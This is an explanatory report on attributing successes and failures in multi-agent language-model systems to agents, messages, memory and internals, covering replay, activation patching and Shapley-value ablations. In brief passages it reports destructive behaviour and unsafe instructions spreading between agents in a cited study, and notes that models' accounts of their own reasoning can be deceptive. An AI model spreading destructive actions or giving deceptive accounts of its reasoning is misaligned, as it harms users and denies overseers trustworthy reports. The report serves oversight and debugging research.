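# Attributing behaviour to modules and communication channels in multi-agent AI systems

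## The parts of a multi-agent system and the questions attribution asks

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI models that work on a task together by exchanging messages. Most current ones run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Each copy of the model has its own job, such as planning, writing code or checking for mistakes. Attribution is the attempt to identify which part of the system caused it to solve a problem, fail at it, or do something nobody asked for. A developer with a failed run wants to know what to repair. Someone overseeing the system may want to know whether one agent caused the trouble or whether it came from the way the agents exchange information.

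### Agents, modules and channels

In a multi-agent system, an agent is a model with its own prompt and role, and possibly its own tools and memory. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent into four parts: a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of tool calls the agent can make, an internal memory, and a decision function that maps the agent's history to its next action. These parts run in a loop. The agent makes a tool call, such as a web search, and the environment returns a result. The system then appends both to the agent's history, which the model reads before the agent acts again.

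Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Many have persistent memory, which outlasts the current input and lets an agent save information and read it later, sometimes during a different task. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists persistent memory and orchestration among the parts that distinguish these systems from a single agent working alone.

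Some parts make decisions without being agents themselves. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to "functional components", which can be full agents or the planning, orchestration and tool-use parts of a program around one model. "Module" is a convenient word for all of these.

A channel is any path by which one module's output can reach another module, whether or not anyone designed it for that purpose. A message is one unit of content sent over a channel. Most messages are text, but some systems send activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input.

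Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. This distinction matters for blame because an orchestrator can ruin a run by giving a task to the wrong worker, even if every message it sends is true.

### Four ways to connect the agents

The topology of a system is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which. Four patterns are common in the research, and *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopts them from Kim and colleagues. The table uses the definitions in *Agents That Matter* and counts one-way links for a team of five workers.

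| Topology | Who can send to whom | Links, five workers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | No agent sends to any other | 0 |
| Centralized | The orchestrator sends to each worker, and each worker sends back | 10 |
| Decentralized | Every worker sends to every other worker | 20 |
| Hybrid | Both of the above: an orchestrator, plus links between all workers | 30 |

The same name can refer to slightly different designs. In the independent system of Kim and colleagues, an aggregator joins the workers' outputs without comparing them. The independent system of Lu and colleagues instead returns the first successful attempt, or the first completed one if none succeeds. The earlier hybrid design also has only some of the possible links between workers, while the later one has all of them.

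Kim and colleagues chose these four designs so that they could credit gains to specific features such as working in parallel, talking to peers, or having a hierarchy. They held prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and changed the structure. On financial analysis tasks, the centralized design raised mean success from 0.349 for a single agent to 0.631. On PlanCraft, which consists of crafting problems from the game Minecraft, the same design lowered it from 0.568 to 0.282. The study used 2025 models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the exact figures will have changed since. Even so, it seems impossible to say what an orchestrator contributes without naming the tasks.

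### A planner, a solver, a checker and a notebook

A small made-up system makes the later methods easier to compare. A planner receives a task and sends a plan to a solver. The solver follows the plan and sends an answer to a checker, which releases the answer, sometimes after correcting it. All three can read and write a shared notebook that persists from one task to the next.

The notebook gives the system channels that are missing from the diagram, which shows the planner, solver and checker as a chain with two links. Any agent can read what another writes in the notebook, even during a task that starts a week later.

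Suppose the system has to work out a bill for a customer who orders 60 boxes at $5 each, with 10% off the goods and $40 for shipping. The right total is $310. But during an earlier job for a different supplier, one of the agents wrote a rule in the notebook that discounts apply to the whole bill, including shipping. The planner reads the entry and puts the rule in its plan. The solver follows the plan and gets $306. The checker reads the same entry, redoes the sum the same way, and releases $306.

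### Four places to put the blame

One can attribute the wrong bill to an agent, a step, a message or channel, or something inside one of the models.

At the level of agents, the planner and the checker are both obvious candidates for blame, since the planner brought the bad rule into the plan and the checker's only job was to catch such errors. Agent-level answers are useful when the available repair applies to a whole agent, such as improving its prompt, giving it a stronger model, or removing it.

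Attributing a failure to a step means finding when the run went wrong. Investigators work from a trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs in one run. Chen and colleagues collected traces in which the record of each step includes which component acted, what it received and what it produced. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and they count a mistake as recoverable as long as a later component still has the job of catching it. Under that rule, the decisive step in the $306 bill is the checker's, even though the planner erred first. Benchmarks of failed runs differ on such rules, so "the step that caused the failure" can mean different things in different papers.

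Attribution can also target a single message or channel, which is narrower than a whole agent. The planner may be good overall but have sent one bad line. Someone could rewrite the line about the discount, leave the rest of the plan alone, and check the resulting total. They could also close the planner's access to the notebook, which changes a channel but leaves every agent in place.

The most fine-grained target is an internal representation, such as a pattern in the planner's activations that encodes "the discount covers shipping" and that the planner uses when it writes the plan. Attributing behaviour to it requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial models usually lack.

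### Average contributions and single outcomes

The notebook can improve results overall and still have caused this wrong bill, so its general contribution and its role in a single error are separate questions. Suppose that over a thousand bills the notebook prevents many mistakes and causes a few, including this one. Removing it would have made this bill correct but lowered the overall success rate.

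The average question has a simple form in the framework of Lu and colleagues. Let $x$ be a task, let $\xi$ stand for the randomness in a run (language models usually sample their words, so the same input can give different outputs), and let $G$ be a score for the run, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then:

$$\text{average effect of changing part } i \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\big[G(\text{run with } i \text{ changed})\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\big[G(\text{run as built})\big]$$

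The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tasks and randomness. Removing a helpful agent gives a negative number because it lowers the score. The formula changes one part and leaves the others as they were. More elaborate schemes, such as Shapley values, average over many combinations of changed and unchanged agents.

To attribute a single outcome, an investigator keeps the task fixed, restarts the failed run from a recorded point with one thing changed, and lets it continue to the end. This procedure is called replay. The result still depends partly on randomness. If the replay produces $310, the change may have fixed the problem, or the solver may have happened to sample a better line of reasoning. Telling these apart takes several replays with the change and several without it.

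### Watching and intervening

The easiest way to gather evidence is to collect a few hundred traces and look for what tends to accompany failure. But events can occur together without one causing the other. In the notebook system, the planner and the checker will often make the same mistake in the same run, and a reader of the traces might conclude that the planner's messages mislead the checker. In the $306 case, both had read the same bad entry. Similarly, hard tasks produce both long discussions and failures, and shortening the discussions need not make the tasks any easier.

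An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a system, with the rest left to respond, made to measure that part's effect. It avoids the problem of common causes because the investigator, not the notebook or the difficulty of the task, sets the part's value. For example, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of latent messages (messages made of activations or other continuous numbers), holds the receiving agent's input fixed and changes only a fact known to the sender. Any matching change in the receiver's answer must therefore have come through the channel between them.

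The same gap between watching and intervening exists inside a single model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, insist on distinguishing the information a network represents from the information its later computation uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, adds that a probe can succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with the property. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that a probe could read the count accurately from final-layer activations, though swapping them no longer changed the network's answer. It also reports that swapping some middle-layer activations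 did change the answer, even though probes could read little from them.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a small text maze where it had to fetch a key and open a door. Before the model began to reason, probes could identify whether it held the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on states they had not seen in training. Yet editing its activations during reasoning gave the researchers only limited control over its next move. Transplanting the text of its reasoning from another decision worked much better, and the model's forced choice of move then followed the transplanted text. In three failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that the wall blocked its chosen direction. Someone with only the probe results would have badly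 overestimated what those activations could control, although this is one model in one maze and other edits might have worked.

Interventions can also be hard to interpret because the rest of the system reacts to them. Hu and colleagues borrow an example from neuroscience. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but permanently damaging the region disrupts the song only temporarily. The measured effect depends on both the region and how everything downstream responds to the change.

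### Activation patching

The best-known intervention inside a single network is activation patching, and several methods for multi-agent systems carry the same idea over to messages. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run, it reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run. If the model now leans towards "Paris", that component carries something that matters to the answer. The usual score is the share of the lost behaviour that comes back, which *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, defines as this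 ratio:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $p$ measure how strongly the model favours the clean answer in the clean, corrupted and patched runs, for instance by its raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". If that difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the component restores 6/8, or 75%, of the behaviour.

One can also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a clean value tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether it is necessary to keep it. The two tests can disagree, as in the notebook system. Suppose the solver makes an arithmetic error and the checker misses it. Repairing either agent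 in that failed run produces the right total, which suggests that both are important. But breaking either one alone in a good run still leaves the total right, because the other agent still works, so each appears unnecessary.

The choice of corrupted input also affects which components patching finds and how large their effects appear. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden finds the components that represent which leader is meant, but misses those that represent that the answer should be a country, since that is the same in both prompts. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect in GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher when they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the subject than when they swapped in a different landmark. The noise method is often called "causal tracing", but so is patching clean activations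 into a corrupted run in general, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term.

### One intervention, one question

An attribution score measures only the effect of the intervention used to compute it. In the example of the $306 bill, replacing the planner's message with a correct plan leads the solver to $310, but the checker still reads the bad entry in the notebook and changes the total to $306. The plan therefore scores zero. The score correctly shows that changing only the plan would not have changed the outcome, but it would be wrong to conclude that the plan did not carry the mistake. Deleting the notebook entry instead makes the bill come out right.

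Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a team of agents for medical consultations, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. Replacing the Specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the score on a medical ethics test by 0.06, the largest ethics gain of any replacement. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model lowered both scores. The ranking of agents by accuracy was close to the reverse of the ranking by ethics, so which agent mattered most depended on the test.

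The result also depended on the kind of change. Replacing the models behind three agents, including the Specialist, raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents from the top of an ethics ranking lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

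## Why interacting agents with memory are harder to inspect than one network

An investigator who has a language model's weights and input has everything that determines its scores for the next word. They can run the model again, stop it at any layer and overwrite any activation, as activation patching requires. The next action of a team of agents may also depend on a notebook entry from last week, what a web search returned at the time, or which agent the orchestrator called first.

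### State in many places

Suppose the solver in the notebook system prices the same order on Monday and Tuesday, reading the same prompt and plan each time, but gets different totals. The cause might be a new notebook entry, an updated price list on a supplier's website, or a new version of a calculator tool. The solver's activations might show that it used a different price on Tuesday, but they wouldn't show where the price came from. Zhu and colleagues point out that interpretability tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored, although an overseer often needs to know why an agent acted on old information.

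Agents can share state other than a notebook. If two agents use the same online account, one can lock the other out by changing the password, and nothing in the message log will link the lockout to the password change.

An investigator who sees three agents make the same error can also easily make the opposite mistake of looking for a message that spread the error, when the agents made it independently. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse" among the ways such systems fail. Agents built on similar models have similar weaknesses, so one input can cause several of them to fail at once.

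### Errors that spread and errors that disappear

In a chain of agents, one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's input. Reid and colleagues warn that errors can cascade this way, and that agents may reinforce each other's errors when they should evaluate them independently. Their work is a risk analysis, not an experiment, but *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the study *Agents of Chaos*. Six agents ran on separate virtual machines, kept their identities and memories in text files, and communicated over Discord and email. Unsafe instructions and destructive behaviour spread between them.

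A mistake can also cause damage long after it occurs. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a module misreads its surroundings at one step. This limits the system's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool two steps after that, and makes an action fail at the seventh step. Someone who examined only the last step might find an agent acting sensibly on bad information.

Other errors never reach the output because a later agent catches them, which makes that agent's contribution hard to measure. Suppose a system has two checkers that each independently catch 90% of errors, so that together they catch 99%. Removing one lowers the rate to 90%, so it appears to contribute only nine percentage points, even though it catches 90% of errors on its own. If the two checkers always catch the same errors, removing either one leaves the rate unchanged.

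Removing an agent also changes what the others read. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an experimenter substitutes an empty message, the agents downstream respond to an input they would rarely or never see in normal operation. The experiment measures the value of having the agent present, which can differ from the value of what it wrote. Repeating the experiment does not remove the difference.

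### Runs that differ by chance

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model always picks its highest-scoring option, but its output can still vary between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. It also notes that replay is exact when the model runs on a local machine with a fixed random seed and handles one request at a time.

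In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted recorded runs of agents working on real software bugs partway through, with the same model, the same history and the temperature at 0. A 4-billion-parameter model diverged from the original run in 90 to 96% of these restarts, and a 14-billion-parameter model in about half. Gonuguntla attributes the difference to the models' different compressed number formats, though the design cannot fully separate the effect of the format from that of the model. None of the 359 restarts changed whether the agent solved the task, but this is weak evidence that the divergence is harmless, because the original runs solved at most 3% of the tasks.

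Fixing the random seed may not help either. In the experiments of *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), a connection error stopped one simulation partway through. When the researchers reran it with the same model, prompts and seeds, the rerun differed from the part that had already finished. They kept the rerun as a complete new run instead of using it to finish the interrupted one.

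An investigator also cannot change one part of a run and assume that the rest of the old log would still have happened. When Gonuguntla swapped in a different model early in a run, about three quarters of the runs departed from the log at the next action. She also tried to predict the results of swaps from each model's separate logged runs. The prediction was wrong in all five cases where either it or the real run was a success. That is a small sample, but a poor record for a method that appears to need much less computation than running the system again.

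### Explanations of the parts

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) point out in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can study each agent in a team separately, using existing tools for single networks. They discuss agents that learn from rewards, but researchers could also train a probe on the planner of a language-model team.

Zhu and colleagues doubt that separate explanations of a system's parts would together explain a failure. They imagine an investigator who has a map of the pixels that mattered to one module, a list of the words that another attended to, and a log of tool calls. These have no common unit, so it is hard to say whether a misread image or a badly chosen tool contributed more to the failure. In a live service with many users, the investigator might have thousands of such explanations and would first need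 to find the ones that belong to the failed request.

They make a related objection to SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, because it needs a score for every combination of present and absent parts. A planner, a solver and a checker have $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and four of them produce no answer because they lack a solver. The success rates of parts that depend on each other also tend to multiply rather than add. If the planner writes a usable plan 90% of the time and the solver executes a usable plan correctly 80% of the time, the pair succeeds 72% of the time. Removing either one loses all 72 points, so the two losses add up to 144 points, twice the pair's success rate. This objection is strongest for a fixed pipeline, since in a team of interchangeable workers most combinations can still produce an answer.

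Zhu and colleagues make their argument without experiments, and I think it applies only to methods that describe one component at a time.

Replay largely avoids the problem. The investigator can change the plan in one set of replays and a tool's result in another, then count the successes in each, so that both effects are measured in the same unit. But the replays have to restart the system faithfully.

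### When a replay is exact

Chen, Sun and colleagues state what a faithful restart requires. They treat a run as a series of decision points, at each of which one agent reads some context and writes one message. Let $\tau_{<u}$ be the trace recorded before decision point $u$, and let $S_u$ be the complete state of the system at that point, including anything nobody recorded. The trace is the state at $u$ if, for every message $a$ that the investigator wants to try,

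$$\mathcal{L}\big(Y_{>u}, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a),\, \tau_{<u}\big) \;=\; \mathcal{L}\big(Y_{>u}, R \mid \mathrm{do}(a_u = a),\, S_u\big)$$

Here $Y_{>u}$ is all later messages, $R$ is the final score, and $\mathcal{L}$ denotes a probability distribution. The term $\mathrm{do}(a_u = a)$ means that the investigator inserted message $a$ instead of letting the agent write one. In words, the trace must predict what follows as well as complete knowledge of the system would.

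A replay that meets this condition is a fair draw from what could have happened after the change, though it need not reproduce the original text. The only remaining error is sampling noise, which shrinks with more replays. The same paper bases C3, a method for crediting single messages, on this property.

Systems fall into three cases:

- **Recorded.** The trace contains everything that affects what follows, including tool results, memory contents and the orchestrator's routing decisions, and the restart restores all of it. The replay is exact.
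- **Resampled.** Some component is random, and the replay draws it again from the same distribution, given the recorded history. The solver's choice of words is an example. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
- **Unrecorded state.** Something that affects what follows is neither in the trace nor drawn again from the right distribution, such as a web page that has changed since the run. The guarantee no longer holds.

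Chen, Sun and colleagues assume that a system has unrecorded state unless someone can show otherwise. To rule it out, the system has to log the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of its tool calls, or resample those calls properly, and record its persistent memory and routing decisions in the trace. Their own experiments meet this condition easily because the agents solve maths problems and each prompt contains only the task, earlier messages and fixed templates. A deployed system with a notebook and web access would need much more logging.

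*Repair or Resample?* (2026) lists similar requirements for reproducing the part of a run before the change. The task, starting state, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the program around the models must always handle the same inputs in the same way. The log must capture every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. The replay may reuse a recorded result only after checking that it has reached the same point and made the same request. The models can be random because the replay reuses their recorded responses.

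Even a complete text record omits the numbers that a model stores as it writes and uses to choose later words. Feeding the text back in makes the model recompute them, sometimes with slightly different rounding. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared this with resuming from the stored numbers, at points where the model was close to choosing a different word. Feeding the text back changed the estimated credit for a word 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the exact resumption did. The difference disappeared with software that makes the arithmetic independent of how the server groups requests. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe the disturbance as averaging out to nearly zero. If so, it mostly adds noise, which more replays can reduce.

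### The empty notebook

Missing memory is more serious because it can make an effect appear where there is none. Suppose the notebook system has to price 200 metres of cable at $3 a metre. The planner tells the solver to multiply the length by the price. But the notebook wrongly lists this supplier's unit as feet instead of metres, so the solver converts the length to 656 feet and gets $1,968 instead of $600.

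An investigator suspects that the planner's message was too vague, writes a clearer one and replays the run 100 times. The log contained only messages, so every replay begins with an empty notebook. Ninety replays give the right total, but so do 90 of another 100 replays with the old message, so these results don't show that the clearer message helped.

| Planner's message | Notebook | Result |
|---|---|---|
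| Old | Wrong unit | Failed (the original run) |
| New | Empty | 90% correct |
| Old | Empty | 90% correct |

The first two rows differ in both the message and the notebook. The last two differ only in the message and have the same success rate, so the new message had no effect in these replays, and the whole apparent improvement came from the missing memory. To learn whether a clearer message could have overcome the bad entry, the investigator would have to restore the entry and test both messages.

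Replaying the old message unchanged is a useful control even when nobody knows what the log left out. If this replay of a failed run succeeds 90% of the time, the replay is probably not reproducing the conditions that made the run fail.

### How much goes missing in practice

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tested replay on 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps by writing code. Liu and Lu ran the recorded code again without calling a language model, which removed the model's own randomness. With the declared settings, 42 of the 71 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

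Most of that gap came from printed text about when login tokens expire. The counts were 66 and 70 on database changes and test results alone. But a replay could pass every check and still differ in ways that mattered later. Liu and Lu rebuilt one run in two ways that agreed on all the checks, then had both versions log out and try to use an older login token. In one version the current token was identical to the older one, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused the next request. In the other the tokens differed, so the older one still worked and the program added an entry to a playlist. The list of cancelled tokens was outside the databases they had compared.

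These were single-agent runs on an old version of one benchmark, and Liu and Lu did not test whether such differences would lead to a wrong diagnosis. Other environments may be easier to restore. Gonuguntla rebuilt her coding environments by rerunning the recorded commands, and 99.99% of the 11,702 returned the same success or error code. That is encouraging, but the login example shows that much can differ even when outputs match.

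### The case for readable systems

A team of agents may be easier to inspect than a single network in one important respect. Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of language-model agents are unusual in being both complex and open to inspection, because they communicate in ordinary language and keep memories in files that people can read. An experimenter can delete a line from an agent's memory file and run the system again. Editing a single network is harder because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers need extra tools to separate the concepts before they can choose what to change.

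Text channels have another advantage. If the planner can reach the solver only through text, what happens inside the planner can affect the solver only through the words it sends. An investigator who replaces the whole message has therefore replaced everything the planner sent with it.

Someone who can read what an agent wrote may still not know why it acted. Najarro and colleagues note that models' accounts of their own reasoning can be incomplete or deceptive, and they recommend checking them against other evidence. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tested whether an agent's written reasoning determines its answer. He took reasoning from an agent built on GPT-4o, reversed the logic of the first step, and had the agent write the later steps again. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how similar the new answer was to the original. If the reasoning determined the answer, reversing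 the first step should usually have changed it.

The answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of maths cases. In one example, the agent had to start from a premise denying that humans cause climate change, and still gave almost exactly its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the answer comes from what the model already knows, and that the written reasoning mostly doesn't determine it.

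The paper's rates warrant caution because the overall figure of 77% comes from 30 reasoning traces, although the paper describes a dataset of 500 questions. The rates by category cannot all come from those 30 traces, because rates of 92% in one category and 96% in another would require at least 35 traces between the two.

The conclusion is also stronger than the experiment supports. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to the familiar answer. In those cases the later reasoning may have mattered a great deal, because the agent could have used it to correct the planted error. This is the same problem as with the two checkers, but within a single agent. The maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues is also evidence against the conclusion, since transplanted reasoning controlled the agent's next move. Khanzadeh proposes changing several steps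 at once in future work, which would give the agent fewer chances to correct the error.

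## Measuring an agent's contribution by removing or replacing it

To find out what an agent contributes, a developer can remove it, run the remaining team on a set of tasks and measure how far the success rate falls. The drop depends on which agents remain. If two checkers always catch the same errors, for example, removing only one may not lower the success rate. Cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a group's winnings among its members, accounts for this dependence by considering every possible subset of the group.

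### The value of a team

Lu and colleagues apply this idea to teams of language models. Any set $C$ of agents is a coalition, and its value is the average score of runs in which only those agents take part:

$$\nu(C) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\xi}\big[G(\text{run with only the agents in } C)\big]$$

As before, $x$ is the task, $\xi$ is the randomness in the run and $G$ is the score. Suppose that the planner, solver and checker have these success rates:

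| Agents present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Solver | 0.5 |
| Planner and solver | 0.6 |
| Solver and checker | 0.6 |
| All three | 0.9 |
| Any set without the solver | 0 |

The simplest score is leave-one-out, the value of the full team $A$ minus its value without agent $i$, or $\nu(A) - \nu(A \setminus \{i\})$. The solver gets 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, and the planner and the checker get 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 each. These scores add up to 1.5, which is more than the team's success rate of 0.9.

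The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, always adds up to what the team gains over having no agents at all. For a team of $n$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(C \cup \{i\}) - \nu(C)\big]$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of agents in $C$, and the bracket is what agent $i$ adds to that coalition. If the agents join the team one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ are already there when $i$ joins. With three agents there are six possible orders, and each agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all six.

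| Order of joining | Planner adds | Solver adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver, checker | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Planner, checker, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Solver, planner, checker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Solver, checker, planner | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Checker, planner, solver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Checker, solver, planner | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.117 | 0.667 | 0.117 |

The Shapley value and leave-one-out differ in how they treat gains that need several agents. The solver achieves 0.5 alone. Adding the planner raises this by 0.1, as does adding the checker, and adding both gives a further 0.2 on top of those two gains. The Shapley value splits each gain equally among the agents it requires, so the planner gets half of the 0.1 it adds to the solver and a third of the 0.2 that requires all three agents, about 0.117 in total. Leave-one-out credits each agent with everything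 lost when it is removed, so the planner gets all of its 0.1 and all of the 0.2, and the solver and the checker each get all of the 0.2 too.

Leave-one-out gives duplicated agents too little credit instead of too much, since each scores zero, while the Shapley value divides the credit between them.

Which score to use depends on the decision. A developer who removes the planner from this team will lose 0.3, which the Shapley value of 0.117 would underestimate. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit, or when the rest of the team may also change.

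Two variants of the Shapley value account for the team's structure. The Owen value sorts the agents into groups, adds whole groups one after another, and then divides each group's credit among its members. The Myerson value counts joint gains only among agents connected by channels within the coalition, and treats disconnected parts as separate teams.

### Four ways to change an agent

The same arithmetic works for changes other than removal, since one can also assign a value to a team in which some agents are altered instead of absent. Lu and colleagues compared four changes:

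- Ablation removes the agent and runs the smaller team.
- In imagined removal, which they call introspective removal, a language model acting as a judge estimates how the team would have done without the agent. Nobody runs the smaller team.
- Model replacement keeps the agent's role, prompt and tools but swaps its model, here GPT-5.4, for GPT-OSS-120B.
- Prompt optimization keeps the model and gives the agent a new prompt. An automatic optimizer wrote the prompts over five rounds, using 100 separate tasks.

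They tested these on PlanCraft, on office tasks involving email and calendars (WorkBench), on research questions over a fixed collection of documents (BrowseComp-Plus), and on competitive programming (LiveCodeBench). Each team had four or five workers, plus an orchestrator in the centralized and hybrid topologies. For each benchmark, they computed the scores on 100 tasks and used another 200 to test the effect of acting on those scores. They ran every configuration three times. A score is the effect of the change, so a removal that hurts performance has a negative score.

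Measured by Shapley values, removing an agent lowered success in 91% of the 80 combinations of agent, benchmark and topology. Removing the orchestrator lowered success the most in every team that had one, with values between −0.16 and −0.34. But replacing the orchestrator's model, GPT-5.4, with a different one generally changed success by no more than 0.04 in either direction, so these teams needed an orchestrator but did not particularly need that model in the role.

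The difference between the effects of removing an agent and improving its prompt is even larger in the programming team. Only the Coder can edit the solution, and removing it lowered the score by 0.62 in the independent topology and 0.64 in the decentralized one. Giving it a better prompt raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03, which suggests that an agent can be essential even when there is little room to improve it.

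Ablation scores can also mix two kinds of importance. Without the orchestrator, the system may be unable to run, and a common solution is to assign such a team a value of zero. Lu and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate an agent's help with the task from its role in keeping the program running. The solver's leave-one-out score of 0.9 in the example has the same problem.

### How concentrated the scores are

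To compare the four changes, Lu and colleagues calculated how evenly each one spreads the scores over a team. Let $p_i$ be agent $i$'s share of the total, ignoring minus signs. The normalized entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

It is 0 if one agent has the whole score and 1 if all have equal shares. The Shapley values in the example give 0.68, because the solver has about three quarters of the total. On PlanCraft, the Shapley scores gave these entropies:

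| Change | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Imagined removal | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |
| Model replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |

In the two topologies with an orchestrator, both kinds of removal concentrate the scores on a few agents, while replacement and prompt optimization spread them out. This makes sense because removing the orchestrator breaks the team, while changing its model does not. The pattern disappears without an orchestrator, and replacement gives the most concentrated scores in the decentralized team.

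The pattern also depends on the formula more than the paper's summary suggests. For the centralized PlanCraft team, replacement scores are the most even of the four with Shapley values (entropy 0.929) but the most concentrated with leave-one-out (0.387). This is probably because most replacement effects were tiny, so a little noise can change the shares a lot. Their median size was 0.012, or about one task in a hundred.

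Replacement scores also depend on the substitute model. In a separate PlanCraft test, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agents with several smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it amounted to removing the agent.

### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Imagined removal is much cheaper than real removal. Scoring every coalition on PlanCraft in all four topologies cost about $27 per run with a judge and $705 with real removals. But the judge was wrong in 30 to 52% of PlanCraft cases, and in most of those it predicted that the smaller team would succeed when it actually failed.

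Stronger models were not reliably better judges. GPT-5.4 overestimated the smaller teams more than GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5-mini a detailed rubric, letting it revise its answer, and taking a majority vote of three judgments, but none of these consistently helped. With the rubric or the revision, it overestimated the average success of coalitions in the centralized and hybrid topologies by 0.43 to 0.47, when the true averages were 0.11 to 0.15.

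A judge that overestimates every team might still rank them correctly. In the centralized PlanCraft team, the rank correlation between imagined and real values was 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the judge, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Repeating real removals on PlanCraft gave a similar correlation of 0.76 to 0.86. In the hybrid team, the correlation between imagined and real values was between −0.08 and 0.14, so the ranking was useless.

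On the programming tasks, the judges did well when the agents worked independently, recognizing that a team without the Coder would almost never succeed. When the agents could communicate, the judges gave teams without the Coder much higher estimates, though those teams still could not edit the solution. On BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, the judges' estimates were worst for the independent teams. They expected success rates of 20 to 50% from teams that nearly always failed. It seems unsafe to use imagined removals without running at least some real ones for comparison.

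### When leave-one-out is enough

A team of six agents has 63 coalitions with at least one member. Leave-one-out needs only seven of them: the full team and the six teams with one agent missing. Across the benchmarks and the four kinds of change, the methods that need every coalition used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as leave-one-out. The difference is smallest for ablation, probably because many of the coalitions that leave-one-out skips are small teams that use few tokens.

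Leave-one-out and Shapley rankings usually agree fairly well. Lu and colleagues found average rank correlations of about 0.8 for ablation and 0.65 for model replacement. Some of this agreement comes from easy cases, where the team collapses without one agent and both methods detect it. When the researchers recomputed the Shapley values with that agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

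Leave-one-out and Shapley scores diverge on WorkBench. Two of its agents have the same job, handling customer records and email, and the full team performs no better with both than with one. Leave-one-out scores were near zero for most agents, while Shapley values also included their contributions to smaller teams. The correlation between the two methods' scores fell to 0.50 and 0.10 in the topologies without an orchestrator.

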